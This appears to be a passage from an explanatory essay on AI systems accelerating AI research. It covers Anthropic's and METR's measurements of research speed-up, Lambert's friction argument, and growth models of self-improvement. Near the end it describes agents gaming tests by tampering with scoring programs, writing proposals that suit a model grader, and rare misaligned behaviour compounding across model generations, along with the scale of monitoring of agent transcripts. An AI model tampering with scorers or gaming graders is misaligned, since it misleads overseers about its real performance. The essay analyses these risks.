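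A small amount of labelled data can help even if the model never trains on it. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that point, the model was also close to its best on all the other tests. A developer without labels could still have noticed the decline, because the model's agreement with itself and the difference between its output and the original model's both jumped when accuracy began to fall.

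## AI systems that do AI research

Most accounts of an intelligence explosion describe AI systems that write the software for the next model, design experiments and look for better training methods. The collapse experiments apply to this process only when the next model is trained on its predecessor's output.

### What passes to the next model

Suppose an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in steps and can run programs) improves a training program so that it trains models in half the time. The developers can run the new program on the same data as before, so the agent's mistakes and habits of phrasing don't enter the training text. Copying a program also involves no sampling, so rarely used lines of code aren't lost.

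The developers can time the old and new programs and compare the test loss of the resulting models. If the new program is worse, they keep the old one. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch tool popularised this kind of loop by letting agents run training experiments to try to lower a model's test loss.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a similar test that the company runs on each new version of its Claude models. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these speed-ups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code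 is and don't show how much faster real training runs would be. The test is more useful for comparing models, since they all started from the same code.

Even with an outside check like this, measurement noise can mislead developers. Suppose agents try 1,000 changes that have no effect, and random variation between training runs shifts each measured loss by about 0.1%. The best of the 1,000 will look about 0.32% better than the original by luck alone. If many of the changes were slightly harmful, developers who always kept the apparent winner could make their program worse. Repeating the test with new random seeds would usually expose the mistake, but it would take more computing power.

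### Research without a fixed target

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured success as

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between them in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic uses in its products.

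The company also tested its models' judgement on real sessions from its researchers' work. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But the researchers had chosen badly at these moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

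Taken at face value, the 64% and 20% figures imply that a model would beat researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours. The rise from 51% to 64% is still some evidence that models' judgement is improving, although a Claude model did the judging.

### How much faster the research goes

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value.

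Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, draws a stronger conclusion in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026). He argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. The estimate depends on both the quality of the code and the weight of coding in research. In one common economic model, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8ᵃ, where *a* is that weight. Output doubles if *a* is a third, but rises by only about 41% if *a* is a sixth.

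Staff estimates are higher but hard to interpret. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey in that report provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the sample size and question framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

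In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. This rating is not an outside check, because the two models may share blind spots. The index also doesn't measure the speed of research, which would not increase if the tasks Claude led had never held up a project.

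The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees over eleven weeks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

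METR based part of this estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

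METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers.

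Anthropic's own estimates had been slightly lower. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report, which said that AI was making research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Mowshowitz notes that the company's September technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the August report. Given the uncertainty, these figures are compatible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

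Training data could still become a bottleneck, as the model collapse argument predicts. METR found no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI speeds up AI research but doubts that this will lead to explosive progress. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on his site Interconnects, he says that recursive self-improvement requires models to keep improving themselves, each improvement to make the next one bigger, and the process not to lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine these conditions, so that progress looks "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

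Lambert thinks one source of friction is that the tasks AI can automate are narrow. An agent can lower a single test loss, but people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He also recalls that automated searches for better model designs caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

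Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents, Lambert writes, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for them every day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

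1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If agents do 90% of the work ten times faster, the project goes about 5.3 times faster. Even if they did that part instantly, the project would go only 10 times faster, because the remaining 10% would take as long as before.

Lambert's last source of friction is organisational. Experiments with the largest models are extremely expensive, and people will still decide who gets the computing power. He thinks this matters less than the other two, but he doesn't expect better models to remove it.

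Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck. But the company argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, people could focus on that and direct far more work than before.

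METR's findings don't settle the disagreement, because a year of faster progress is too short to distinguish the two views. Lambert expected AI tools to bring a big step forward in 2026, so a single doubling of the pace, followed by steady progress at the new rate, would fit his view. Good's hypothesis requires the pace to keep rising because each generation of AI is better at research than the last.

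### Why friction is not collapse

Lambert's frictions make each round of research less productive, but they don't undo earlier rounds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out a standard model from economics that makes the difference clear. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. The rate of progress is

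dA/dt = δ × Lλ × A¹⁻ᵝ

where *L* is raised to the power λ and δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and reflects duplicated effort. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β is positive and reflects how much harder new ideas become to find.

If AI does the research, *L* equals computing power times *A*. With a fixed amount of computing power, the equation becomes

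dA/dt = k × Aʳ, where r = 1 + λ − β

More friction means a lower *r*. The table shows how *A* changes if it starts at 1 and *k* is 0.69 per year, so that *A* doubles every year when *r* is 1.

| r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 10.6 | No finite value |

In the last row, *A* reaches infinity after about 2.9 years, so the equation must stop describing reality before then. In the first row, the friction is severe, but *A* still rises, and no value of *r* makes it fall. In the replacement loops, by contrast, each round could remove something that later rounds could not recover.

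Similar agents that keep proposing the same idea show the lack of variety that Karpathy complained about in synthetic text. In research, though, this repetition mostly wastes computing power, because trying an idea ten times doesn't erase the other recorded results.

The essay adds a limit unrelated to data quality, which is the time each trip around the loop takes. Capability can become infinite in finite time only if that time shrinks toward zero. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a few weeks, capability can still rise extremely fast, but it can't become infinite in finite time.

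Whether *r* is above 1 in practice is an empirical question. METR's July 2026 note *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, introduces a paper that models whether the feedback could sustain an acceleration by itself. METR's later finding of a doubled pace doesn't settle that question, because AI can speed up research without the speed-up sustaining itself.

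### Where the data problem could return

The research loop avoids collapse as long as developers can test what their agents produce. Timing a training program takes hours, but finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take months or years. Developers could train agents in research judgement by having a model grade their proposals, but that would bring back the loops in which models grade their own answers, and the agents might learn to write proposals that suit the grader. Chen and colleagues find that automated researchers already write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. They also cite evidence of "scientific amnesia", in which systems get better results from one research campaign to the next without accumulating knowledge of how to do research.

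Agents could also reintroduce the risk of model collapse by writing their successor's textbooks and exercises, or the programs that score its answers. The results on synthetic data and imperfect verifiers would then apply directly, as would the remedies of keeping human data and using outside checks. One reader of Lambert's essay expects future models to generate almost unlimited useful data from mathematics. That is plausible where a proof checker can verify the data, but mathematical data wouldn't help a model learn an obscure composer's birth date.

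Anthropic raises a more serious version of this concern, that rare misaligned behaviour in today's models could compound as models build their successors. Unlike the loss of tails, which makes rare cases disappear, this would make a rare fault more common. The fault would resemble the fixed shift that each model in the earlier calculations added to the next, and more data from the same models would not remove it.

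Agents can also learn to exploit the tests, which is the reward hacking that DeepSeek tried to avoid. Suppose an agent honestly solves 30% of the tasks in a test and gets another 40% marked as solved by tampering with the scoring program. A developer who trusted the 70% score would credit the agent with more than twice as many tasks as it solved. If the developer also used that score to choose training methods, the loop would favour methods that produced more cheating, and the results would look like rapid self-improvement.

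To prevent this, someone has to check how the agents got their results, using a standard that the agents can't influence. The volume of work makes that difficult. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. The company's automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them to people.
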